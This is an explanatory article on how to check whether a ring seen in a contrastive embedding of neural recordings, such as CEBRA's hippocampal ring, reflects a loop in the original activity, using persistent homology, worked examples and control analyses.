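# Testing for rings and loops in the original activation space instead of the contrastive embedding

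## What it means for neural activity to form a ring, and how a ring is detected

Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and they usually compress the recording before they look at it. The result is often a three-dimensional plot in which each point represents the activity of the whole population at one moment. In some of these plots, the points trace a ring. If the activity itself forms a ring, that would suggest that the population represents something circular, such as the direction an animal faces. A ring produced by the compression would not be evidence of this, but it can look the same on the plot, so researchers have to check for the ring in the activity before compression. The main tool is persistent homology, a method from topology that finds holes in a set of points.

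### Activity as a cloud of points

Cutting a recording of N neurons into M short time bins gives M lists of N firing rates. Each list is a point in an N-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron, and the M points together form a point cloud. *Topological Neuroscience* (Curto and Sanderson, 2025) explains that persistent homology needs only the distances between these points, $D_{ij} = \|r_i - r_j\|$, where $r_i$ is the list of rates in bin i.

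The original space is the space these points lie in before a contrastive encoder transforms them. For an artificial network, its coordinates are hidden units instead of neurons. Some encoders take several bins as input at once, and the original space then has one coordinate for each neuron in each bin, so ten bins of 100 neurons give 1,000 coordinates.

Head direction cells show how a ring could arise in such a space. Each of these neurons fires most when the animal's head points in one direction. As the head turns, some neurons stop firing and others start. After a full turn the first ones are active again, so the point representing the population's activity returns to roughly where it started. People can't see a curve in 100 dimensions, so researchers compress the data into fewer dimensions.

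### The contrastive embedding

A contrastive embedding is a low-dimensional map that a neural network learns by pulling chosen pairs of samples together and pushing other samples apart. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA, a contrastive method for neural recordings that chooses its pairs by time, by behavioural labels or by both. Training minimises a quantity known as the InfoNCE loss:

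$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\psi(x,y_+)+\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\psi(x,y_i)}\Big],\qquad \psi(x,y)=\frac{\varphi\big(f(x),f'(y)\big)}{\tau}$$

Here $x$ is the reference sample, the activity at some moment. The positive sample $y_+$ is activity from a moment that should be close to the reference by the user's criterion, and the negative samples $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ are, in the simplest case, activity from random moments in the recording. The encoders $f$ and $f'$ turn activity into embedded points, and for a single recording they are the same network. $\varphi$ measures how similar two embedded points are, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws of samples. The first term falls as the positive sample moves towards the reference, and the second falls as the negative samples move away.

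If the encoder sends every moment to the same point, all similarities are equal and cancel, so the loss is $\log n$. If instead $\tau$ is 1, the positive sample coincides with the reference (similarity 1), and all negatives are at right angles to the reference (similarity 0), the loss is $\log n - 1$.

In most of their analyses, Schneider and colleagues scale each output to length 1 and use the dot product as $\varphi$. The scaling puts every embedded point on a sphere, so the points in a three-dimensional CEBRA plot lie on the surface of a ball.

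The choice of positive samples matters just as much. With a discrete label, such as running direction, CEBRA picks a random moment with the same label as the reference. With a continuous label, such as position, it first collects the changes in position that occur over a fixed time offset. It then draws one of these changes at random, adds it to the reference's position, and picks the moment whose position is closest to the sum.

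The formula does not include the distance between $x$ and $y$ before encoding, so two moments with very different activity can end up side by side if the labels pair them or if the sphere has no better place for them. A ring in an embedding, including the one that Schneider and colleagues found in rat hippocampus, may therefore not reflect a ring in the original activity. They also show that CEBRA will not learn a structured embedding if no mapping exists between the labels and the activity, so labels alone cannot produce a ring from unrelated activity. However, activity can contain enough information to place each moment on a ring without having the shape of a ring.

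### Growing balls

Persistent homology starts by drawing a ball around every point and growing all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, an edge links their centres. When three points are all linked to one another, the triangle between them is filled, four mutually linked points give a filled tetrahedron, and so on. The structure of points, edges and filled pieces at a given scale is the Vietoris–Rips complex. Scale means the diameter of the balls, which equals the longest distance at which two points are linked. Some authors give the radius instead, which halves every figure.

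At scale zero, no points are linked, so each is a separate piece. As the scale grows, the pieces merge, and at some scale a chain of links may close around an empty region. This is the birth of an H1 loop, a one-dimensional hole. The loop dies at a larger scale, when filled triangles cover the region. The difference between the two scales is the loop's persistence. Software usually draws each hole as a bar running from birth to death, and the full set of bars is called a barcode.

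Betti numbers count the holes at a given scale. $\beta_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of loops, and $\beta_2$ the number of enclosed cavities. A ring has the Betti numbers (1,1,0) and a hollow sphere has (1,0,1). A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has (1,2,1), because one loop runs the long way around, another runs around the tube, and the tube encloses a cavity.

The count comes from ordinary linear algebra. One matrix, $\partial_1$, sends each edge to the difference between its two end points. Along a closed path every end point cancels, so closed paths are exactly the combinations of edges that $\partial_1$ sends to zero. A second matrix, $\partial_2$, sends each filled triangle to the path around its rim. Paths of that kind enclose no hole, and subtracting them leaves the loops:

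$$\beta_1=\dim\ker\partial_1-\operatorname{rank}\partial_2$$

Betti numbers of (1,1,0) do not prove that activity lies on a thin ring. Curto and Sanderson point out that a cylinder open at both ends has the same Betti numbers as a circle, since one can shrink the cylinder onto its rim without opening or closing a hole. The activity may therefore spread over a band, for instance because the overall firing rate varies as well as the angle.

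A barcode from real data also contains many short bars that arise by chance, so the analyst must decide how long a bar has to be to count as a loop. Curto and Sanderson describe a common method. The analyst shifts each neuron's activity in time by its own random amount, which destroys the coordination between neurons but keeps each neuron's firing pattern, then recomputes the barcode and records the longest bar. Repeating this many times, a thousand in one study they discuss, gives a null distribution, and a loop in the real data counts if its bar is longer than nearly all the bars in that distribution. This test guards against loops produced by chance but can still miss a real one. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, found that noise spread over many dimensions can hide even a perfect circle.

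Edges enter the complex in order of length, so the sequence of complexes depends only on the rank order of the distances. An embedding that stretches or squeezes distances without changing their order produces the same holes in the same sequence. An embedding can therefore create or remove a loop only by reordering distances.

### Twelve points on a circle

Twelve points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 show where the two ends of a bar come from. Neighbours are 30° apart, and the straight line between two points k steps apart has length $2\sin(15^\circ\times k)$. Only six different distances occur, so the complex changes only six times.

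| Scale | Longest link | Edges | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.52 | none | 0 | (12,0,0) |
| 0.52 | 1 step | 12 | (1,1,0) |
| 1.00 | 2 steps | 24 | (1,1,0) |
| 1.41 | 3 steps | 36 | (1,1,0) |
| 1.73 | 4 steps | 48 | (1,0,3) |
| 1.93 | 5 steps | 60 | (1,0,0) |
| 2.00 | 6 steps | 66 | (1,0,0) |

The loop appears at scale $2\sin 15^\circ$, or about 0.52, when neighbouring points are joined. Triangles first appear at scale 1.00, but they are thin and lie along the rim, so they do not fill the loop. The formula for $\beta_1$ confirms this, since the 24 edges contain 13 independent closed paths and the 12 triangles fill 12 of them, leaving one.

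To close the hole, a triangle must contain the centre of the circle, so its three sides must go all the way round. Three sides of at most three steps each cover at most nine of the twelve steps. Three sides of four steps cover all twelve, and points four steps apart are separated by a distance of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. The loop therefore dies at that distance, with a persistence of about 1.21. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, give a general theorem for evenly spaced points that confirms both ends of the bar.

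The same theorem explains why the table lists three cavities even though the points all lie in a plane. Four triangles of the right size to cover the hole appear at the same scale, each rotated one step from the last. One covers the hole, and each of the other three encloses a cavity with it. These cavities last only from 1.73 to 1.93. They are by-products of the construction, but an analyst who counted every bar, however short, would report them as structure.

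The birth of the loop depends on how densely the points cover the circle, and its death on how large the circle is. With 24 points, the birth falls to 0.26 and the death stays at 1.73. Removing one of the 12 points delays the birth to 1.00 and cuts the persistence to 0.73. If three neighbouring points are removed, the link that would close the loop appears at 1.73, the same scale as the triangle that fills it, so no loop registers even though the nine remaining points lie exactly on a circle. For neural data, this means that coverage matters as much as tuning. If an animal hardly ever faces one third of all directions, a direct test may miss a ring that the same neurons would trace if the animal faced every direction.

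### Distance along the data

An alternative to straight-line distance is geodesic distance, which approximates how far one would travel between two points while staying on the data. It is the length of the shortest path through a kNN graph, which links each point to its k nearest neighbours. For the 12 points and k = 2, the graph is a closed chain of 12 links. Opposite points are 2.00 apart in a straight line but 3.11 apart along the chain, close to the true half-circumference of 3.14.

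Using geodesic distances changes the barcode. The same loop still appears at 0.52 but lasts until 2.07, the length of four 0.52 links, so its persistence rises from 1.21 to 1.55. On less regular shapes, the choice of distance can affect more than the length of a bar. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) warns that choosing between straight-line and geodesic distance can strongly affect the topology of the complex.

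A single wrong link can distort many geodesic distances. In the 12-point circle, a link across the middle would cut the distance between two opposite points from 3.11 to 2.00 and shorten the paths between many other pairs. Damrich and colleagues think that single links like this explain why geodesic distances did poorly in their tests.

### A loop in the embedding, in the activity or in the dynamics

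The claim that "the activity forms a ring" can mean that the embedding has a loop, that the activity has a loop, or that the network's own dynamics hold states on a loop. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

The claim about the embedding is the easiest to support. It requires a barcode of the embedded points and applies only to those points. To support the claim about the activity, the same computation has to find a loop in the original space that stands out from the null distribution there.

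The claim about dynamics is of another kind, because it concerns how the network moves from state to state. An attractor, in the definition that Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, use, is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. In a ring attractor that set is a closed loop, and a state that lands somewhere on the loop stays there, or nearly so. *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) reduces the idea to two equations:

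$$\tau_r\,\dot r=r_0-r,\qquad \tau_\theta\,\dot\theta=I(t)$$

The distance $r$ from the centre always relaxes back to the fixed value $r_0$, so the effect of any push inwards or outwards fades. The angle $\theta$ changes only when an input $I(t)$ arrives, so a push along the ring has a lasting effect. The ring can therefore store a direction and update it by adding up turn signals.

A loop-shaped set of states can arise from different dynamics. For states that have settled onto a ring, *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes motion along it as $d\theta/dt=f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle around the ring. If $f$ is zero everywhere, every state stays put and the network is a ring attractor. If $f$ is never zero, the state keeps circulating, as in an oscillator. If $f$ is zero at only a few angles, the state drifts until it reaches a stable one and stops, so the network can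 store only a few directions. A recording that sampled the whole ring would give much the same point cloud, and the same barcode, in all three cases.

The loop may also come from the network's input. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that periodic inputs, such as the orientation of a visual stimulus, can impose topological structure on neural activity, and that a network can also generate such structure internally. Neurons that merely respond to a rotating stimulus will trace a loop for as long as the stimulus rotates, even if the network has no tendency to hold a state once the rotation stops.

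Khona and Fiete describe how to recognise an attractor in a real system. Its states stay within a small, low-dimensional part of the space, return there after a disturbance, and remain stable for a long time without input that favours one state over another. A barcode can help test the first of these properties. Testing the others requires an experiment that disturbs the network or removes its input, or, in a simulated network, examining the equations. *CANNs* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for continuous attractor networks, includes a simulated ring attractor of 512 units whose activity traces a closed loop in a two-dimensional plot. That loop does reflect the network's dynamics, but the evidence for this is the connectivity that the programmers chose.

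### How original the original space is

Few tests run on raw recordings. Researchers commonly smooth the activity over time, keep only some of the moments, or reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, and the analyst keeps the first few. In a prominent example, a test found a torus in the activity of grid cells, neurons that encode an animal's position. Curto and Sanderson report that this test reduced the activity to six principal components and 1,200 moments before computing any distances. Tests therefore differ in how close they stay to the original space, and interpreting their results requires knowing how the data were processed first.

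Each step can change the scale at which a bar starts or ends. Keeping every second point of the 12 leaves a hexagon, whose loop appears at 1.00 instead of 0.52 and still disappears at 1.73. Smoothing moves the points for successive moments closer together, so a path through the space closes into a loop at a smaller scale.

PCA alters the data much less than a contrastive embedding does. It uses neither labels nor chosen pairs, and because it is linear, it cannot bend a straight line into a ring. But dropping dimensions can only shorten distances, so two ends of a curve that are far apart in the full space may be close together in the remaining components. For example, one turn of a coil spring looks like a closed ring when viewed along its axis. If a loop persists as the analyst keeps more components, it is less likely to be an artifact of dropping dimensions.

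## A constructed case: a line that the embedding closes into a ring

Unlike PCA, a contrastive encoder is nonlinear, so it can bend a straight line until the ends nearly meet. The usual output space and the loss both favour this, and circular labels can cause it on their own. A line of 100 points is enough to show how it happens and how to detect it.

### The pressure to fill the circle

CEBRA's usual scaling puts every embedded point on a circle when there are two outputs and on a sphere when there are three, whatever the data and even before training. The points on a circle could still bunch together on a short arc, which has no loop.

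What spreads them out is the loss. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number $M$ of negative samples grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches a sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

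The first term measures alignment and is lowest when the encoder maps both members of every positive pair $(x,y)$ to the same point. The second term, in which $x^-$ is a random sample, measures uniformity. It is lowest when the embedded points cover the circle or sphere evenly, if an encoder can achieve this.

An encoder with two outputs was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using two random alterations of the same photograph as a positive pair. It spread the photographs almost evenly around the circle. An untrained network and a network trained to predict the content of each photograph both spread them less evenly. There is no reason to think the photographs themselves form a ring.

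The same two terms show what happens to a line. Take 100 evenly spaced points on a line segment, numbered 0 to 99, and let each point's positive sample be the next point along. They could stand for a population whose activity shifts steadily from one state to another over a trial. With $\tau=1$, four ways of laying the line on the circle give these values:

| Layout | Angle between successive points | Alignment term | Uniformity term | Sum |
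|---|---|---|---|---|
| all in one place | 0° | −1.0000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| half way round | 1.8° | −0.9995 | 0.537 | −0.462 |
| once round | 3.6° | −0.9980 | 0.236 | −0.762 |
| twice round | 7.2° | −0.9921 | 0.236 | −0.756 |

Wrapping the line once around the circle gives the lowest loss of the four. Stretching the line from half a turn to a full turn barely worsens alignment, because successive points stay close together, and it greatly improves uniformity. The loss pushes points 0 and 99 apart as negatives, but it does the same to all other pairs, and spacing the points evenly around the circle is the best compromise.

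This pressure towards a ring is weaker with three outputs. A line cannot cover a sphere evenly because it has fewer dimensions than the sphere's surface. A ring around the equator has a uniformity term of 0.236, as before, while covering the whole sphere evenly would lower it to 0.161. A line that winds over the sphere can get closer to 0.161 than the ring does, so the loss does not favour a ring in particular.

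Schneider and colleagues use this difference when they treat the Betti numbers of a sphere, (1,0,1), as the default result for three outputs and a ring as a sign of structure. By the same reasoning, the default for two outputs is a ring, so a ring in a normalised two-dimensional embedding is no evidence about the activity. A ring in three dimensions is better evidence, provided the labels did not produce it.

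### Labels that join the ends

The preprint of the CEBRA paper, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), derives the similarity that the encoder would learn if training reached the lowest possible loss:

$$\psi^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of drawing $y$ as a positive sample for $x$, $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability of drawing it as a negative, and $C(x)$ does not depend on $y$. Neither this formula nor the loss includes the original distance between the two moments. If the sampling rule pairs point 99 with point 0 as often as with point 98, the ideal encoder places points 0 and 98 equally close to point 99.

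Whether CEBRA's sampling rule links the two ends of the line can depend on how the analyst codes the label. Suppose points 0 to 99 are labeled 0°, 3.6°, 7.2° and so on up to 356.4°. For point 99, the rule adds a typical change of 3.6 to the label and gets 360. If the labels are ordinary numbers, the closest label is 356.4, so the rule picks point 99 again and never crosses from one end of the line to the other. If the labels are angles, 360° equals 0° and the rule picks point 0. Coding each angle by its sine and cosine also puts 0° and 356.4° side by side.

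CEBRA allows this by design. According to the preprint, the sampling need not be related to the process that generated the data, because users vary it to test which neighbourhood relations they can impose on the activity. A low loss then shows that the encoder can infer the label from the activity. This is easy for the line because every point has its own position and so its own label. The loss would be just as low if the activity really formed a ring.

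### Comparing neighbours at the seam

Now suppose the encoder has wrapped the line once around a circle of radius 1, with point 0 at 0° and point 99 at 356.4°. One way to check the result is to find each point's k nearest neighbours in the original space and in the embedding, then compute the fraction that appear in both sets, called the neighbour overlap. A false neighbour is among the k nearest only in the embedding, and a missing neighbour is among the k nearest only in the original space.

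With k = 4, only the four points nearest the ends of the line change neighbours:

| Point | Neighbours on the line | Neighbours in the embedding | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 98, 99, 1, 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 99, 0, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 to 97 | two on each side | the same | 4 of 4 |
| 98 | 95, 96, 97, 99 | 96, 97, 99, 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 99 | 95, 96, 97, 98 | 97, 98, 0, 1 | 2 of 4 |

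The mean overlap is high, at 98.5 percent, even though the embedding places points 0 and 99, the farthest pair on the line, next to each other. More data make the average even more misleading. For N points and an even k, the lost fraction is $(k+2)/(4N)$, so 10,000 points with k = 4 would give an overlap of 99.985 percent for an equally false ring.

The average fails because it counts every error equally. Point 0 loses points 3 and 4 as neighbours, but this is a small error because both are still among its eight nearest points in the embedding. Its new neighbours, points 98 and 99, are a larger error because they come from the other end of the line.

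The analyst therefore has to look up the original-space distance between every pair of neighbours in the embedding, then check the largest distances and where on the ring they occur. The wrapped line has 200 neighbouring pairs in the embedding. In 197 of them, the points are one or two steps apart on the line. In the other three (0 and 99, 0 and 98, and 1 and 99), they are 98 or 99 steps apart. These three pairs form the seam, and without them the ring is an open chain. False neighbours scattered all around a ring would suggest noise instead, because the ring would not depend on the pairs at any single place.

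An embedding can also make the opposite error and cut a ring open into a line. In that case, the two columns of neighbours in the table would swap places. The mean overlap would again be 98.5 percent, and the error would show up as missing neighbours, which are pairs adjacent in the original space that lie at opposite ends of the embedding.

A barcode of the original points also shows that they don't form a ring. Points on a straight line produce no H1 loop at any scale, whereas the embedded ring has one from about 0.06 to about 1.75. In a recording, the activity may follow a curve whose ends are fairly close together, so distance along the data can show a seam more clearly than straight-line distance. Noise also makes the contrast between near and far points less sharp than it is here.

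### A gap does not reopen the ring

A loop can appear in the barcode even if the encoder leaves a gap between the two ends. Suppose the 100 points cover 330° of the circle, leaving a visible gap of 30°. The ends link at scale $2\sin 15^\circ$, about 0.52, creating a loop that lasts until about 1.73. The 12 evenly spaced points on a full circle gave the same bar, so the barcode does not distinguish a horseshoe from a sparsely sampled ring.

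The neighbour comparison with k = 4 does not help either. Successive points are now 3.3° apart, so the four nearest neighbours of point 0 all lie within about 13° of it, while point 99 is 30° away. Neighbour overlap is 100 percent for every k up to 8.

The barcode can still be used to locate the seam, because every H1 loop appears when a particular link enters the complex. Here that link joins points 0 and 99. These points are the farthest pair in the original space, so the loop exists only because the embedding moved them closer. An analyst who reports a loop in an embedding can easily check how far apart the link's end points are in the original space, whatever value of k the neighbour comparison used.

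Wider gaps shorten the bar, as removing points from the 12-point circle did, but even a 90° gap leaves a persistence of 0.32 if the points densely cover the rest of the circle.

### Drawing a circle from random data

The points on the line have an order, which the encoder preserves everywhere except at the seam. In *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings*, Heiter, Vandaele and colleagues (2023) tested whether an embedding can show a circle when the data have no such order. They added a term to an ordinary embedding loss that rewards the persistence of the longest H1 loop in the embedding. Because this topological loss rewards a loop directly, unlike the contrastive loss InfoNCE, the experiment measures how easily an embedding can be made to form a loop, not how often contrastive training produces one.

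The first test used 50 points on a circle, with noise in 500 dimensions. A two-dimensional PCA plot showed the circle poorly. Adding the topological term raised the persistence of the loop from 0.42 to 1.38, while the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the data the projection loses, rose only from 0.0632 to 0.0634. But the same procedure also produced a similar-looking circle from 50 random points that had the same 500-dimensional noise and no circle.

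The circle appeared because the random data had far more dimensions than points. A flat projection can then move one point in the plot without moving the others, so almost any arrangement of the points is possible. When the random data had only 10 dimensions, the circle was much fainter, even though the researchers gave the topological term more weight.

Reconstruction error did not distinguish the right shape from the wrong one. When Heiter and colleagues rewarded a second loop in the data that contained one circle, the embedding showed two loops of similar persistence, and the error was about the same as with one. Optimisation could also miss the true loop. In a set of 100 points in 10 dimensions, where all dimensions had equal variance and two of them contained a circle, optimisation that started from the PCA plot settled on a spurious hole, although starting from the correct two dimensions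 gave a lower total loss.

UMAP, a common method for drawing two-dimensional maps of data, formed a circle without an excess of dimensions. It is more flexible than a linear projection because it moves each embedded point freely. The researchers applied it to measurements from 154 cells that follow a branching path, and again rewarded a circle. With a weight of 10 on the reward, no hole appeared, but at 50 the cells formed a circle. At 100 the circle grew, and the cells from the tips of the branches were mostly outside it.

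A contrastive encoder falls between these cases. It maps all the points with one function, so it cannot place each point independently as UMAP can, but the function is nonlinear, so it can bend the data in ways a flat projection cannot. An encoder that takes several time bins at once may have a thousand input coordinates, and a short recording may not contain many more moments than that. Heiter and colleagues concluded that their method cannot and should not be used to test whether a shape is present in the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend using embeddings in general to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means.

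### Why an encoder might have to preserve the shape

A serious objection is that an encoder that keeps distinct points distinct must map a line to a line and a ring to a ring. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) defines topology as the structure that survives every homeomorphism, a continuous deformation with a continuous inverse. A circle and an ellipse have the same topology, while a circle and a filled disc do not. By a standard theorem, a continuous, one-to-one map on a compact set (for ordinary shapes, one that is bounded and includes its edges) is a homeomorphism onto its image. Standard neural network encoders are continuous, so the theorem applies to any that also keep distinct points distinct.

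*Visual Language Hypothesis* (2025) makes this argument specifically for contrastive training. According to the paper, training changes lengths, angles and local neighbourhoods but does not change the data's topology, as long as the encoder does not merge distinct points.

The reply is correct for a ring that closes exactly. A continuous encoder can wrap a segment around a full circle only by sending two different points to the same place, so it is not one-to-one. But the wrapped line stops at 356.4°, and a continuous, one-to-one encoder can stretch a segment over that arc. The arc has the topology of a segment, as the theorem requires, yet the 100 points on it still produce an H1 loop from 0.06 to 1.75. This is possible because the theorem applies to the continuous curve, while the barcode depends on the distances between sampled points, which a homeomorphism can change by any amount.

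CEBRA's identifiability results offer stronger protection. They state conditions under which the encoder recovers the hidden variables behind the activity up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). An affine map can stretch or tilt a straight line but cannot bend it, so a line cannot become a ring under these conditions. The results build on *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), which assumes that the hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that each hidden state produces different data, and that positive samples cluster around the reference in a bell-shaped pattern suited to the sphere.

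Training on time and training on labels break different assumptions when the data are a line:

| Assumption | Wrapped line, pairs chosen by time | Wrapped line, pairs chosen by circular label |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden variable covers its range evenly | holds | holds |
| With normalised output, the hidden variable lies on a circle or sphere | fails: it lies on a segment | holds: the label is an angle |
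| The similarity measure fits how often the rule pairs two states | fails: points 0 and 99 never form a positive pair but end up adjacent | can hold |
| Activity varies smoothly with the hidden variable, and no two values give the same activity | holds | fails: activity jumps from one end of the line to the other between 356.4° and 0° |

When pairs are chosen by time, retraining CEBRA without normalisation, with squared distance as the similarity measure, is a useful check on a ring. The guarantee then requires the hidden variable to lie in a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A segment is convex, so the encoder should now return a line if the other conditions hold. If a ring still appears, it still needs a test in the original space.

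For circular labels, the theorem says that the encoder recovers the label and discards everything else in the activity. It also assumes that the activity changes smoothly as the label passes from 360° back to 0°. The line cannot meet this assumption, because any continuous map from a circle to a line sends at least two angles to the same point. Citing the theorem to defend a ring therefore assumes that the activity closes up, which is what is in dispute.

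*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* adds that minimising InfoNCE is known to tolerate minor departures from the assumptions, but replacing a circle with a line is not a minor departure. The preprint also proves that two CEBRA models trained to the lowest loss agree up to a linear map, and that this agreement depends very little on how the data arose. Finding the same ring in ten training runs, or in several animals with the same task and labels, does not show that the ring is in the neural activity itself, because if one run closes a line into a ring, the others can close it in the same way.

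### Encoders trained on data of known shape

Experiments with known shapes could show how often real encoders make these mistakes, but most published ones address other questions. The experiment closest to the wrapped line is a synthetic benchmark by Schneider and colleagues. They drew a label $c$ uniformly from 0 to 2π and placed hidden states, with some noise, around the curve $(c,\,2\sin c)$. This curve is open, with its ends 2π apart, even though the label looks like an angle. A random nonlinear map then turned each state into the firing rates of 100 simulated neurons, and random spiking added more noise. The dataset had 15,000 moments.

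CEBRA, trained with the label, recovered the hidden states better than UMAP, t-SNE (another mapping method) and pi-VAE, a generative model that also uses labels. The score was $R^2$, the share of variance in the true states that a linear regression from the embedding explains. This is a partial test for a false ring, because if an embedding had closed the curve into a perfect circle, a linear regression could explain at most $6/\pi^2$, or 61 percent, of the variance in $c$. The result is evidence that CEBRA can keep an open curve from collapsing better than the other methods can, but $R^2$ does not measure the number of loops, and a curve with a narrow gap could still produce a loop.

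*Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) shows the reverse problem, in which real loops disappear in the embedding. One of its experiments uses points from two concentric, ring-shaped clusters and forms positive pairs by rotating a point about the centre. Rotation changes the angle but not the distance from the centre, so the loss pushes the encoder to discard the angle. The two rings become two separate clusters along a single dimension. This was intended, because the experiment is about when classes become easy to separate, but an analyst who saw only the embedding would find no loop in data that had two.

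The identifiability results exclude this case with a diversity condition. Roughly, the choice of positive samples must carry information about every hidden variable, and a random rotation carries none about the angle. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the condition in a controlled comparison of two sampling schemes on spheres. In the first, positive samples scatter around the reference in all directions. In the second, some coordinates of the reference stay fixed while the rest vary, which violates the condition even though the hidden variables lie on a sphere. For neural data, if the labels or the sampling leave out the circular variable, a missing ring in an embedding is as open to doubt as a visible one.

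## The hippocampal ring found with CEBRA

Schneider and colleagues found their ring in recordings from rats running back and forth on a straight track. They confirmed it with a barcode computed from points that had already passed through the encoder. The barcode shows that the embedding has a loop, but it is less direct evidence of a loop in the original activity.

### How a straight track could produce a ring

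The recordings come from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, in four rats. Each rat ran along a 1.6 m track and received water at both ends. Implanted probes recorded 48 to 120 neurons per rat, and Schneider and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes in 25 ms bins. Each bin's label consists of the rat's position and two binary values that give its running direction.

Many CA1 neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. On a narrow track, many of them fire mainly when the animal runs in one direction, so the population activity can follow different paths on the outward and return runs. These paths form a ring if they meet at both ends of the track, and two separate lines with no loop if they stay apart. If the cells fired the same way in both directions, the return run would take the population back through the states of the outward run, and the activity would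 form a single line.

The label does not determine which of these cases holds. For continuous labels, CEBRA takes a change in label from anywhere in the recording, here over ten bins, and adds it to the reference's label. Most of these changes shift the position and keep the direction the same. A few come from turns and flip the direction, but CEBRA can apply them to a reference anywhere on the track, so it pairs outward and return moments as readily in the middle as at the ends. If the analyst codes direction as a separate discrete label, CEBRA never pairs outward and return moments. This counts in favour of the hippocampal ring, because neither version joins the strands only at the ends, whereas the angle labels on the line of 100 points paired its two ends directly.

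The loss could still bring the ends close enough for the barcode to show a loop. If each strand covers 150° of a circle, with a 30° gap at each end of the track, the barcode has a loop from about 0.52 to 1.73 even though the strands never touch. This is the same loop as for the line with a single 30° gap.

### The published test

Schneider and colleagues drew 1,000 random points from a CEBRA-Behaviour embedding (the version that uses labels) and computed a persistent cohomology barcode, which lists the same holes as persistent homology. They did this for embeddings with 3, 8, 16, 32 and 64 outputs. They also trained 500 embeddings on shuffled labels and used the longest bar for each kind of hole as the threshold. They counted only the bars longer than the threshold and found the Betti numbers of a ring, (1,1,0).

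The threshold is strict, because if the real embedding were no different from the 500 shuffled ones, its longest loop would be longer than all of theirs only about once in 501 times. The researchers also used the loop to assign each point an angle, which matched the rat's position across the embedding sizes. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the loop, and the loop is related to the track.

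With three outputs, the encoder can use only the surface of a ball, where a tangled curve might close up for lack of room. Finding the ring with 64 outputs as well rules out that explanation, because there is plenty of room. Points spread evenly over the sphere would give a default result of (1,0,1) with three outputs. With 64, they would enclose only a 63-dimensional hole, which a barcode that stops at cavities does not detect, so the default would be (1,0,0). A ring gives (1,1,0), which differs from both defaults.

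But the five embedding sizes don't give independent measurements of the brain, because they all use the same activity, labels and loss. If that combination closed an open curve into a ring in three dimensions, it could do the same in 64.

Shuffling the labels does not alter the neural activity, yet it changed the result from a ring to Betti numbers of (1,0,1), which are those of an evenly covered sphere. If the activity has a loop, the embedding trained on shuffled labels did not show it. So one cannot infer the topology of the activity directly from the topology of an embedding.

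The comparison with shuffled labels also does not exclude a false ring. Angle labels can produce a ring from the line of 100 points, and this ring would disappear if the analyst shuffled the angles, because neighbouring points would no longer have neighbouring labels. The false ring would therefore pass the test for the same reason as a real one, which is that the activity contains information about the label.

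Shuffled labels are also a weak control. In three-dimensional embeddings, the median error in decoding the rat's position was 5.8 cm with the true labels and 44.7 cm with shuffled ones. The shuffled embeddings had therefore lost almost all information about the track, not just the ring. A stronger control would keep the labels informative but remove the reason to expect a ring. For example, one could train CEBRA on the outward runs alone, which should give a line. If a loop still appeared, the loop in the full data would be much weaker evidence.

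### The ring without behavioural labels

Schneider and colleagues also report a ring for CEBRA-Time, which chooses positive samples by time and uses no behavioural labels. This is the best evidence in their paper that the position labels did not create the ring. If they had, one would not expect it to appear without them.

The support is only partial, because CEBRA-Time uses the same kind of encoder, the same loss and the same normalised output as CEBRA-Behaviour. The statistics are also weaker. The paper's Methods describe sampling 1,000 points and using shuffled labels to set a threshold for CEBRA-Behaviour, but CEBRA-Time has no labels to shuffle. Setting an equivalent threshold would require training CEBRA-Time models on randomly paired moments.

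Pairing by time can also favour a loop when behaviour repeats. Suppose a population's activity moves along the line of 100 points 50 times, jumping back to the start between passes. Point 0 then follows point 99 after 49 of the 50 passes, so pairing by time joins the two ends, as circular labels did. The line becomes a ring because the task starts over, even though the activity at its two ends is as different as before.

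Experiments with separate trials often have this structure. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) trained mice on virtual tracks where each trial ended at a wall and the next began after two seconds of darkness. If an analyst cut out the dark periods and joined the trials, a time offset of ten bins would pair the last moments of one trial with the first moments of the next.

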